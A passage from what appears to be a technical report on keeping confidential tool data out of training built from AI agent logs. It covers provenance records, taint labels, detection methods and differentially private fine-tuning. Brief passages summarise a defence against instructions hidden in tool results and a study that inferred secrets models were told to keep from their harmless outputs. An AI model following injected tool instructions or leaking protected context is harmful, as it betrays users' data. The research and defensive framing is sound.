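| 7 | 48,250 | Line 3 | Confidential | Copied |

Developers can store such records in existing formats. W3C PROV is a general vocabulary for describing things, the activities that used or produced them, and whoever was responsible. OpenTelemetry, a standard for tracing software, records each operation with its timing, parent operation and any attributes a developer adds.

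Many agent logs put a tool call, its arguments and its result in one record, but a loss mask needs the call separated from the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, makes this separation and links each call to its result.

A trace can also omit where a tool got its content. If a coding agent runs a script that reads a customer file, the trace may show only that the script ran. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) combines the agent's trace with the operating system's record of processes, files and network connections. It links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. A developer could use these records to find out that harmless-looking terminal output came from a customer file. But this monitoring increased median running time by 62 to 409 percent on three test workloads.

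### How far to trust a record

Wang and colleagues distinguish four origins of a provenance record:

| Origin | How the record arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The program running the agent writes it | Line 3 is the database's reply to line 2 |
| Inferred | A person or a model judges it afterwards | "Above 40,000" in line 4 depends on line 3 |
| Declared | The agent reports it | The agent states that it took the amount in line 5 from line 3 |
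| Derived | A program computes it from other records | Line 7 depends on line 3, because it depends on line 4, which depends on line 3 |

Instrumented records cover the tool results, so a loss mask on observations needs no other records. But no log directly records whether a sentence the model wrote depended on a tool result. Someone has to infer this or rely on the agent's declaration, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest kind of record. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. Line 4 has the same weakness, since it is only the model's own account of why it escalated.

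*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) shows how declared records can be useful without being fully trusted. The system protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The agent must report where each tool argument came from and whether the value is verbatim, derived or generated, and the system removes these extra fields before the tool runs.

The program then checks the reports against the log. A value that the agent claims to have copied from a trusted source must appear in that source's text. The program also searches earlier results from untrusted tools for each value, and it treats any source it can't identify as unknown. On the developers' own benchmark, the full system blocked 96.8 percent of attacks and allowed 96.4 percent of legitimate runs. These figures don't measure how often the agent's reports were right, and Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the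 checks only reduce dependence on the reports.

In the Halden Freight log, this method would cover the amount in line 5 but not the text in lines 4 and 7, because the agent reports sources only for tool arguments. A developer could ask the agent for sources in its final answer too. The developer should remove the extra fields from the log before training, or the student will learn to write them.

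### Why strict taint rules mark almost everything

A taint is a sensitivity label that passes from a source to everything derived from it. In an ordinary program, the code shows which variables contribute to a result. A language model has no such code, and any word it writes may depend on anything in its context. The cautious rule is therefore

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n),

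where the inputs are everything in the context. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this rule to decide which actions an agent may take, and describe it as sound but possibly too conservative. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), tracking labels through a language model remains an open problem, and the union is all that anyone can currently assume.

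Under this rule, everything the model writes after line 3 is confidential. Even a later answer to a question about office hours would be confidential, an effect security researchers call label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in multi-agent systems, mostly on tasks with 20 tool calls each. An agent that received labelled content kept the label and passed it on with its context. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, the label reached about 5 percentage points more of the calls if messages went through a central coordinator than if agents communicated directly. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread, but none of the simulated arrangements stopped it.

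The simulation involved no language models, so it shows how labels spread under the strict rule, but not how much information spreads. A support company could still apply the finding about tool allocation by having one agent make all the customer lookups and tell the others only whether a price is above the limit. Someone would then have to decide that this answer can be shared without a label, a step known as declassification.

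Labels also have to be kept when an agent stores text for later use. Suppose the agent saves a note that Halden Freight pays 48,250 and reads it a month later. The log of the later run contains the price but not the database lookup that produced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) saves the labels alongside the note and restores them when an agent retrieves it.

### Decisions that reveal a value

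Suppose the developer removes the amount from line 5 and leaves "Escalate Halden Freight to a manager." The line no longer contains anything from the database's reply, but the agent would not have written it if the price had been 31,000. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through a decision instead of through copied or reworded content.

Under Cai and colleagues' definition of implicit flow, a tool result influenced a later action if replacing the result with neutral content would make that action disappear or change. By this test, the receipt in line 6 also depends on the price, although the table above gives the receipt no sensitivity.

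The escalation by itself reveals little about the price. If all whole-number prices below 100,000 are equally likely, learning that the price is above 40,000 provides log₂(100,000 / 60,000) ≈ 0.74 of the roughly 17 bits needed to identify it. A developer may reasonably accept that leak when the data is a price, but the same kind of flow would be more serious if the agent had referred a patient to a cancer clinic.

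When an agent's plan is written out as a program, a checker can follow implicit flows. *SPA* (2026) gives each step the label

label(step) = pc ∪ label(x₁) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ),

where the x's are the values the step uses and pc, the program-counter label, comes from the conditions that led to it. In a plan with the line "if the price is above 40,000, escalate", the escalation inherits the price's label even if it doesn't mention the price.

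An ordinary agent makes this decision inside the model, so there may be no written condition to label, or even a span to tag. For example, if the log of a customer who pays 31,000 contains no escalation, a reader can infer that the price is no higher than 40,000.

### Outputs that reveal context they don't state

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a model's ordinary outputs can reveal information in its context. They put a random number in the context of eight commercial models and told each model to keep it secret. They then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers of the same length, and trained smaller models to guess the secret from the answers.

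Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every direct request for the secret, but the best attack recovered all the two-digit secrets from both models. It recovered 82 percent of the four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The proposed explanation is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, so the number can be inferred from what its answers leave out. In support of this, the attack could not recover other numbers of the same length in the same context. A more forceful instruction could also make the leak worse. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attack got 5.4 percent of digits right after a one-line instruction and 64.3 percent after a long policy, while random guessing would get 10 percent.

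In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues tested whether everyday outputs revealed which facts about a user were in the context. A language model that looked for stated facts detected 8.2 percent of the facts that were in the context and falsely flagged 2.4 percent of those that were not. At the same false-alarm rate, a classifier trained on the target model's outputs detected 14.0 percent. The test covered only one user profile.

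The price in the Halden Freight log is probably safe from this kind of attack, because nobody told the agent to protect it. A password next to an instruction never to reveal it is at greater risk. The attacker also had to know the secret's length and collect many outputs from the same model. Fairoze and colleagues didn't train a student on those outputs, so we don't know whether a student would absorb the secret. Still, searching a log for stated content can't prove that the log is free of the secret.

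### Finding the spans that depend on a tool

Exact string matching finds 48,250 in lines 4, 5 and 7. It misses paraphrases, calculated values such as a monthly price of 4,020.83, and the escalation.

Fuzzy matching accepts partial overlap. Cai and colleagues use the score

similarity = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text,

where a common subsequence consists of characters that occur in both texts in the same order. They flag ordinary matches at 0.15 or above. "48,250" and "48,000" share four of six characters, for a score of 0.67. But "48,250" and "40,000" share three, for a score of 0.5, so the same check would flag the approval limit that the employee wrote. For prices, it would be better to convert the text to numbers and flag those within, say, 1 percent of the original.

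Other methods compare meaning. Embedding similarity represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that this fails on short or restructured outputs. It instead gives a separate language model the sensitive records and the proposed output, and asks it whether the output is safe.

Cai and colleagues combined several of these methods and tested them on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a tool result to a later action. Their program first checks for copied text, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way if the tool had returned something neutral. The program found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms.

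Most of the 13 misses involved content the agent had reworded repeatedly or stored between sessions. The false alarms mostly came from either text on the same topic as the tool result or facts the model could have produced without it. The benchmark, which Cai and colleagues built themselves, tests whether a flow reached an action, not whether the program found every affected span.

A more direct test is to remove the tool result and see whether the model's output changes. In the Halden Freight log, removing line 3 has little effect on line 7, because the model can still copy the price from line 4. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on inputs with duplicated content. Removing one copy at a time distinguished used inputs from unused ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69. The developer therefore has to find every earlier copy and remove them all together.

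*GIF* (2026) measures the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, but this method has a different weakness. Xu and colleagues show that such signals shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the output token, so a model that copies 48,250 with near certainty gives almost no signal. The same factor keeps the model from memorizing a visible price, so the copies that pose the least risk in training are also the hardest to detect by this method.

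Sightline uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. A model can attend to text without using it, so Xu and colleagues train a classifier on labelled examples to tell the difference. They set its threshold so that it misses about 1 percent of the inputs that affect the output. At that setting, it correctly ruled out 44 to 66 percent of the inputs that had no effect. The 1 percent is an average that holds only if new logs resemble the labelled examples. Sightline also works only on whole outputs, so it can link line 7 to the database but can't pick out the digits.

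| Method | Published accuracy | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matching copied text | Found all 60 flows with copied text | Not reported separately |
| Comparing meaning | Found 75 of 85 reworded flows | Not reported separately |
| Asking a model whether the action would still occur | Found 37 of 40 implicit flows | 457 tokens per question |
| Asking a model to label each input | Depends on the model and prompt | About 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds per input |
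| Removing one copy of the input | AUROC of 0.54 to 0.69 with duplicated content | At least one extra model run per input |
| Classifying attention | Misses about 1 percent of real flows | 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per output |

If the support company has 10,000 logs with 20 model-written steps each, labelling one input per step would take 30 days of continuous processing at 13 seconds per input, or about 11 hours at 0.2 seconds. Long agent contexts would probably take longer.

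### From tags to training actions

None of the tagging systems described here was built to filter training data. Nor is filtering among the six uses of provenance that Wang and colleagues list, which are verification, attribution, debugging, safety enforcement, audit and recovery. Their survey is not exhaustive, so a published pipeline that filters agent logs by provenance tag may exist, but none turned up here. A developer building one could map the tags to actions as follows:

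| Tagged content | Action |
|---|---|
| A tool result | Mask it from the loss, and replace sensitive values if they must leave the input too |
| A copied value | Apply the same replacement as in the tool result |
| A value calculated by a known formula | Recalculate it from the invented inputs |
| Reworded free text | Have the teacher write a new response |
| A decision that depends on the value | Keep it if someone has approved what it reveals; otherwise run the task again with an invented customer |
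| Text that may depend on a sensitive source | Review it, or drop the trajectory |

### What happens to the spans a tagger misses

Suppose 50 logs contain a lookup of Halden Freight's price, which appears four times in each log, for a total of 200 spans. A tagger with 98 percent recall finds 196 of them on average and misses 4. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. For a 95 percent chance of missing none, it would need 99.97 percent recall.

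The harm depends on which spans the tagger misses. The loss mask still covers a price missed in line 3, but if the tagger misses the price in line 4, the model is trained to output a price whose source has been redacted, as in any incomplete redaction. Three of the four occurrences of the price in each log are targets, so about three of the four misses would probably be harmful in this way. Some models in the canary experiments memorized a redacted code after only four appearances.

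Misses are unlikely to be independent. A tagger that doesn't recognize "just over 48,000" will miss it every time the agent uses the phrase. A tagger with an average recall of 98 percent could therefore catch every copied price but perform poorly on paraphrases.

The developer can reduce the harm by checking the cleaned logs again. Searching for all the removed values, including rounded and recalculated versions, would catch some of the misses. The developer could also run the starting model over each cleaned log and look for target digits it gives a very low probability, since the tool output they came from may have been removed.

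### What overtagging costs

A cautious tagger has the opposite problem. Suppose 6,000 of the company's 10,000 logs include a customer lookup, on average halfway through the run. Under the strict taint rule, the model-written steps after each lookup are confidential, and the developer can drop the whole log or mask only those steps:

| Treatment | Steps lost, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Drop every log with a lookup | 120,000 |
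| Mask every step after a lookup | 60,000 |
| Mask only the steps that depend on the lookup | 12,000 |

The last figure assumes that a fifth of the later steps really depend on the database, so the strict rule would mask 48,000 steps unnecessarily. In a test on an agent, Sightline removed about half of such false labels. Removing half here would keep 24,000 steps from being masked, but missing 1 percent of the dependent steps would leave 120 of them untreated.

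The masked steps would also be among the most useful, because the agent compares prices, escalates renewals and reports results after looking something up. A developer could apply the strict rule to passwords and medical details, where one missed copy may be serious, and a more selective tagger to delivery dates and routine prices.

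## Differentially private fine-tuning on agent logs

If a tagger misses a few mentions of Halden Freight's price, those mentions stay in the training data. Differentially private fine-tuning limits how much a model can learn from any one log, including the parts the tagger missed.

### What the guarantee promises

Differential privacy (DP) compares two training runs whose data differ by a single unit, such as one log. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible trained models,

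Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit of training data can raise the probability of any training outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of units. The parameter ε is also called the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection.

Suppose Halden Freight's price is equally likely to be any whole number below 100,000 and appears in only one unit. Someone with no access to the data has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. If δ is negligible, someone with the trained model has at most an e^ε in 100,000 chance, which is about 0.003 percent at ε = 1 and 3 percent at ε = 8.

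The same ε protects less if the value is easy to guess. For a yes-or-no field, an attacker's chance of guessing correctly is limited to about 82 percent at ε = 1, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. Another attacker may only want to know whether a log was in the training data. If they wrongly flag 1 percent of unused logs, they can identify at most 2.7 percent of the training logs at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows up to 99.97 percent.

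These limits hold however the attacker prompts or inspects the model, because no computation on the trained model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this property post-processing invariance in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*.

### DP-SGD step by step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

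1. The program includes each training example in the batch independently with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch. The gradient is the change in the weights that the example calls for.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate.
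5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

With n examples in the dataset, steps 3 to 5 give

update direction = ( Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ) / (qn).

Clipping prevents any single example from changing the sum of gradients by more than the clipping threshold C, and the added noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. The maximum change and the noise both scale with C, so the privacy budget doesn't depend on C.

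Every step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer must also track the total. The simplest rule adds up the ε and δ of all the steps, but programs called accountants calculate tighter totals from q, σ and the number of steps. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained on 6,988 mathematics problems for 50 steps, with an expected 128 problems per step. A noise multiplier σ of 0.484 gave ε = 8, and about twice as much noise gave ε = 1.

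The privacy calculation holds only if the training code matches its assumptions. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, assumed random sampling in their accounting but used shuffled batches of fixed size in their experiments. They warn that shuffling can give worse privacy, so figures obtained this way should not be reported as guarantees for real private data. Published privacy budgets also usually leave out the privacy loss from trial runs used to choose settings.

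The noise grows with the number of weights being trained, p, and its typical length is σC√p. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it was eight to nine times as long as the largest possible sum of clipped gradients. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the useful part of the gradient is more consistent. Developers often train a small adapter to keep p low. Zheng and colleagues reduce the noise further by finding the few directions in which the weights mainly move during a short private training run, then adding noise only along those directions. They report results close to those of training without DP.

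DP-SGD also takes more computation than ordinary training because it needs a separate gradient for each example. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) cites training times up to 20 times longer. Newer implementations reuse parts of the calculation and come close to the speed of ordinary training. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) finds that the usual way of dividing computation among model size, batch size and number of steps is far from the best one under DP. Choosing the division specifically for DP reduced computation by a factor of 5 to 100 at similar quality.

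### Why DP-SGD needs no detector

DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole example, so in the Halden Freight log the limit covers the price in line 3, its copies in lines 4, 5 and 7, a paraphrase such as "just over 48,000" and the decision to escalate. The developer doesn't have to know which of these is sensitive. The limit also covers implicit flows, which are the hardest for a tagger to find.

Differentially private fine-tuning limits what the model learns from any one log, whether that is a secret or a useful lesson. If only one log shows how to handle a renewal in two currencies, the model will barely learn the procedure, just as it will barely learn the price in that log.

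A loss mask is still useful with DP-SGD. An unmasked account number makes the gradient long, and clipping then shrinks the whole gradient, including the part that teaches the escalation rule. Masking the database's reply leaves more of the permitted gradient length for the agent's own actions. This follows from how clipping works, but none of the experiments described here tested it on agent logs.

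Each example's gradient must also depend on that example alone. Zhao and colleagues point out that a statistic shared across the batch before clipping would break the privacy guarantee, because one record could then change another's contribution. The masked loss would have this problem if it divided by the number of target tokens in the whole batch, so it should divide by the number in each trajectory instead.

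### What counts as one unit

The privacy unit is whatever the two datasets in the definition differ by. In an agent log, it could be a single step, a whole run, everything from one user, or everything about one customer:

| Privacy unit | What the guarantee covers | Why Halden Freight's price may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One step written by the model | Three steps in the same log contain the price |
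| Trajectory | One complete run | Other runs look up the same price |
| User | All runs by one employee | Other employees look up the same price |
| Customer organization | All runs that concern Halden Freight | The price may follow from a list that applies to every customer |

Group privacy extends a guarantee for one unit to several. If training is (ε, δ)-private for one unit, then for k units together it is

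(kε, k e^((k−1)ε) δ)-private.

Suppose a developer splits each log into turns and trains with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per turn. The price in the Halden Freight log is a target in three turns, so the guarantee for the price is ε = 3 and δ = 3 × e² × 10⁻⁶, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. This protection is still useful because the chance of guessing the price stays at about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose the unit is a trajectory, ε is 2, and fifty logs contain the price. The group guarantee then has ε = 100. Since e¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³, this guarantee rules nothing out. The developer could truthfully advertise ε = 2 while giving Halden Freight no formal protection.

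Charles and colleagues derived a tighter calculation of ε for DP-SGD. In their tests with up to ten examples per user, ε grew almost in proportion to the number of examples, whereas it grew exponentially under the general method. Even with proportional growth, ε would be very large for fifty logs.

Repeated contributions from the same person are also a practical risk. Northeastern University's *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* describes attacks that determine whether a person's data was used in fine-tuning. The attacker needs only a few samples of that person's writing, and these need not have been in the training data. The attacks were sometimes almost perfectly accurate.

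### Protecting everything from one user

Two methods extend DP-SGD's protection from single examples to users. The first caps the number of examples per user, samples and clips them individually, and adds enough noise to cover a user's whole contribution. The second samples users, averages the gradients of several examples from each, and clips the average. Fifty logs about Halden Freight would then have no more influence on a step than one log about another customer.

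*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, which has 125 million parameters, on two datasets. The first consisted of emails from Enron employees, with the sender as the privacy unit. The median sender contributed two emails and the most prolific contributed 5,049. The second consisted of book summaries, with the book as the privacy unit.

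They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Data and method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, examples clipped individually | 33.50 | 31.01 | 28.51 | 19.53 |
| Emails, average per sender clipped | 33.36 | 30.98 | 28.32 | 18.64 |
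| Summaries, average per book clipped | 27.29 | 27.15 | 27.02 | 24.12 |

The choice of method hardly mattered, but DP raised perplexity on the emails by about 50 percent, even at ε = 8. On the summaries, it raised perplexity by about 12 percent, and tightening the privacy budget to ε = 1 made little further difference.

Charles and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a 350-million-parameter model on questions from a programming forum and on news articles. Both methods improved on the model without fine-tuning, but sampling whole users generally worked better, especially when each user's examples were diverse. Logs about one customer may be fairly alike, which would reduce the advantage of sampling users. Charles and colleagues report that sampling users was significantly better under strict privacy budgets, whereas Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential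 privacy*, name strict budgets on the news data as an exception. A developer should therefore test both methods.

In most of this work, the user is whoever wrote the text. For a support agent, that is the employee, but the confidential data belongs to the customer. Protecting a customer such as Halden Freight therefore means grouping the logs by the customer they concern, which creates two difficulties.

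Some logs concern several customers. The methods above assume that each example belongs to one user, so the company would have to split such logs, drop them or find a method that allows overlapping groups. It also has to know which customers each log concerns. Recorded database lookups identify most of them, but may miss Halden Freight if an employee mentions it only in free text. Although DP-SGD doesn't need a detector for sensitive spans, a customer-level guarantee still requires a reliable way to group logs by customer.

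A small company may also have too few customers to keep the noise low. The noise has to be large enough to hide one unit's contribution, and it is then divided by the batch size. With 128 units per step, the noise in each coordinate is σC/128, while with 10 it is σC/10, almost 13 times as large. Charles and colleagues worked with hundreds of thousands of users, but a support company might have a few hundred customers.

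### Facts that appear in many logs

Agents query the same databases and documents repeatedly. If five hundred employees' logs contain the same internal discount table, removing one employee's logs leaves 499 copies. Training can satisfy user-level DP and still produce a model that has memorized the table, because the model would have learned it without any one employee's logs. DP is designed to let models learn what many units have in common.

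That is desirable for the escalation rule, but not for a shared database password or a licensed document that the agent opens in every run. DP also offers little protection against internalization. If thousands of logs contain results from a toxicity predictor, the relation between compounds and results is the kind of shared pattern that private training is meant to preserve.

Confidential text doesn't always come in separate units with one owner. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites Brown and colleagues (2022) for the point that private information in language is unstructured and depends on context. Halden Freight's price may appear in a database reply, a manager's comment and another customer's complaint about unequal treatment. All three reveal the same secret, but they come from different sources, and no file boundary separates them from the company's other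 data.

Hu and colleagues removed duplicate emails from the Enron data before training. Removing duplicate agent logs helps only a little, because two runs that look up the same price are rarely identical. One may be a renewal and the other a billing complaint. To reduce the number of copies of the price, the developer has to deduplicate by fact, for example using the identifier of the database record that each tool call returned.

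A contribution cap is more flexible. If the company keeps at most three logs per customer and trains with ε = 1 per log, group privacy gives ε = 3 for the facts in those logs, provided that no other log mentions them. The drawback is that the company must discard the other logs, which for Halden Freight would be 47 of 50.

The best cap on examples per user depends on the privacy budget. When Chua and colleagues clipped emails individually at ε = 1, keeping five emails per sender gave a perplexity of 34.26, compared with 35.23 for ten. At ε = 8, ten did slightly better, with 28.51 compared with 28.74 for five. A larger cap provides more varied data but requires more noise. For per-example clipping, Ganesh and Charles recommend setting the cap at the median number of examples per user, which avoids compute-intensive trial runs.

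A cap on logs per customer doesn't reduce the copies of the discount table or the password, because both appear in logs about every customer. Treating each document as a privacy unit, as Chua and colleagues did with books, would suit a supplier of licensed content. But an agent may read several documents in one run, so the units would overlap again. It is simpler to replace a known shared secret before training and rely on DP for details that occur in only a few logs.

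### What attacks find after private training

Attacks on trained models often find less leakage than the formal guarantee allows. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) fine-tuned two GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text that contained a canary with an eight-character secret code. Roughly 92 copies of the canary made up 0.25 percent of the training samples. Without DP, a fully fine-tuned model could write the whole code.

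Differential privacy sharply reduced the canary's exposure for every fine-tuning method tested, even with a fairly large ε. It also made a membership attack on a separate news dataset much less successful, and lowering ε made little further difference. The guarantee covered single samples, so by group privacy it gave no meaningful guarantee for a canary with 92 copies, although the clipping and noise still suppressed the canary in practice.

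This is encouraging, but the test was limited. Du and colleagues tested only one secret, and they ranked the true code among 1,000 candidates that the model had generated rather than among all possible codes.

Hu and colleagues show that another model with the same guarantee may leak much more. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on invented profiles of authors and asked the models which genre each author wrote in. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, adjusting the noise each time to keep ε the same. They compared only models that achieved at least 90 percent of the best improvement on held-out text.

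At ε = 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model named the right genre for more than 80 percent of the authors, while others had learned very little. The differences between models grew with model size, ε and the number of paraphrases of each fact. Paraphrasing had quadrupled the size of the dataset behind the 80 percent figure. By group privacy, four versions of a fact raise ε from 8 to at least 32, so the high leakage doesn't contradict the guarantee. Agent logs are similar in that the same fact appears in many conversations.

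A developer therefore can't test one model at ε = 8, find little leakage, and assume that another model at ε = 4 is safe. Hu and colleagues also found that settings chosen for better performance tend to increase memorization. The support company would have to audit the model it intends to release, using canaries that recur about as often as its real customer data does, in different wordings.

Das and colleagues suggest low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small adapter, as an alternative to DP that takes less compute. They compared LoRA, full fine-tuning and DP-SGD on four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. One of the datasets contained simulated customer-support conversations with names, order numbers and tracking codes. They measured privacy by the loss on sensitive tokens in the training data, and usefulness by the loss on ordinary tokens in new data. Separating the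 two kinds of token is sensible because an average over all tokens mixes tracking codes with words that any model could predict.

By these measures, LoRA without added noise protected privacy almost as well as DP-SGD, with much less computation. But Du and colleagues found that LoRA without DP was as prone as full fine-tuning to extreme memorization of a repeated canary. The two experiments used different models, data and measures, so repetition may not be the only reason the results differ. *Leaky Students* found that adapters reduced leakage from distilled students but left it well above chance. LoRA looks useful for reducing memorization of details that occur rarely, but it gives no guarantee, and the canary result is a reason not to rely on it for facts that agents look up often.

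### Private distillation

Distillation can also use DP-SGD. *DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the student in on-policy distillation on a private dataset. The teacher stays fixed, and it doesn't need differentially private training as long as it is public or was trained without the private data.

They distilled GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, into a student with 82 million. These are the student's perplexities at ε = 2:

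| Method | Restaurant and business reviews | Patent abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD without a teacher | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| DP for both teacher and student | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| Student trained on synthetic text from a private teacher | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| DP-OPD | 41.68 | 30.63 |

Using a teacher clearly helped, but the advantage over synthetic text is less certain. Khadem and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper. When they varied the loss on the patent data, only one of five versions beat 32.43, and the other four scored between 32.63 and 34.31. They didn't train a student without DP, so their results don't show how much DP reduced performance.

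The condition on the teacher matters for agents. If the teacher has the database's reply from the Halden Freight log in its context while it scores the student's version of that run, the reply affects only that log's gradient. Clipping and noise should then protect it, provided the reply counts as part of the same unit. But if the company had fine-tuned the teacher on all its customer logs, the teacher's probabilities could carry Halden Freight's price into the gradients for other logs, and the privacy guarantee would fail.

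### Private reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues applied differential privacy to reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to each problem and gets a reward for each correct one.

The program combines all eight answers to a problem into one gradient and clips it once. The privacy unit is the problem with its reference answer, and the number of answers doesn't affect the privacy budget. If the program clipped each answer's gradient separately, removing one problem would remove eight clipped gradients, and the noise would have to be eight times as large.

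They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on two mathematics datasets and a multiple-choice test of common sense. They also tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning with the same budget, ε = 8. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | 66.7 |
| Supervised with DP, on the model's own correct answers | 49.3 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
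| Supervised with DP, on reference answers | 48.6 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with DP | 51.6 | 74.3 | 71.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without DP | 52.1 | 75.4 | 77.3 |

Private reinforcement learning kept about 85 to 90 percent of the non-private gain in mathematics and 45 percent on CommonsenseQA. The mathematics percentages are rough because the non-private scores come from separate single runs with different settings. About half of the gain on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. When Zhao and colleagues also counted correct answers in other formats, the gain over the untrained model fell from 2.5 to 1.3 points.

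Private training reduced performance slightly when the model had little to learn and substantially when it had more to learn. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because noise slows learning, which matters less if the model needs only a small improvement. On MATH, tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The supervised results are discouraging for private fine-tuning on long agent logs. Supervised training produced no measurable improvement on worked mathematical solutions, but it matched reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, where each reference answer was four tokens long. Zhao and colleagues propose that in a long solution, most of the clipped gradient goes to the derivation, which leaves little for the answer. A trajectory with dozens of tool calls would divide the same limited gradient among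 even more tokens. A developer could split trajectories into shorter examples, but would then have to clip the combined gradient of each trajectory's examples to keep the trajectory as the privacy unit.

Other groups have also made policy updates private. Zhao and colleagues describe Wu and colleagues' private version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, and a policy-gradient method that applies DP to whole trajectories. Both use a learned reward model and one response per record. "Trajectory" is the general reinforcement-learning term for a sequence of actions and doesn't imply that the method was tested on tool-using agents.

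### When the agent calls tools during training

None of the studies described here tested private training on an agent that uses tools over several turns. Running such an agent during reinforcement learning would raise problems that don't arise with single-turn mathematics.

The private data may be in the tool rather than the training set. Under a prompt-level guarantee, the protected unit is a task, such as "Prepare the renewal for Halden Freight." But the renewal price is in a database, and the agent may look it up for a hundred other tasks. The guarantee limits the influence of each task, but not the influence of a database record that the agent reads in many of them.

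Tools can also connect runs that should be separate. If one run escalates a renewal and another run then reads the ticket queue, the first task affects the second task's gradient, but Zhao and colleagues' proof requires each gradient to depend only on its own record and the current weights.

A company could address both problems by making the customer the privacy unit and giving each run a fresh copy of the tools that contains only that customer's records. All the tasks about Halden Freight and its database entry would then form one unit, with a single clipped gradient at each step. The agent would get no practice finding the right customer among thousands, so the company would have to teach that separately with invented records.

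## Preventing absorption in training or restricting tool access at deployment

A developer can limit what an agent does by keeping an ability out of the model's weights, or by putting the ability in a tool and controlling who may use that tool. Withholding an ability reliably usually takes some of both, because restricting the tool achieves little once the model has absorbed what the tool does, and an unrestricted tool makes the ability available even if the weights lack it.

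*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) suggests a design of this kind for companies that keep their weights private. The company removes dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, from the pre-training text and connects the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

### The argument for keeping an ability in a tool

Suppose the tool is the program that predicts the toxicity of chemical compounds. The argument for relying on access control has four premises:

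1. The base model can't make the predictions itself.
2. Training the model to use the program doesn't teach it to make them.
3. The developer can withhold the program from people who shouldn't have it.
4. Nothing else within the agent's reach supplies the predictions.

If all four premises are true, an untrusted user can't get the predictions from the agent, but they may be able to if any one is false. Which premise is weakest depends on the ability. The first is fairly safe for Halden Freight's renewal price, because a base model won't have learned the price unless it leaked. It is much less safe for toxicity, because ordinary pre-training text contains a lot of chemistry.

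### What the base model already knows

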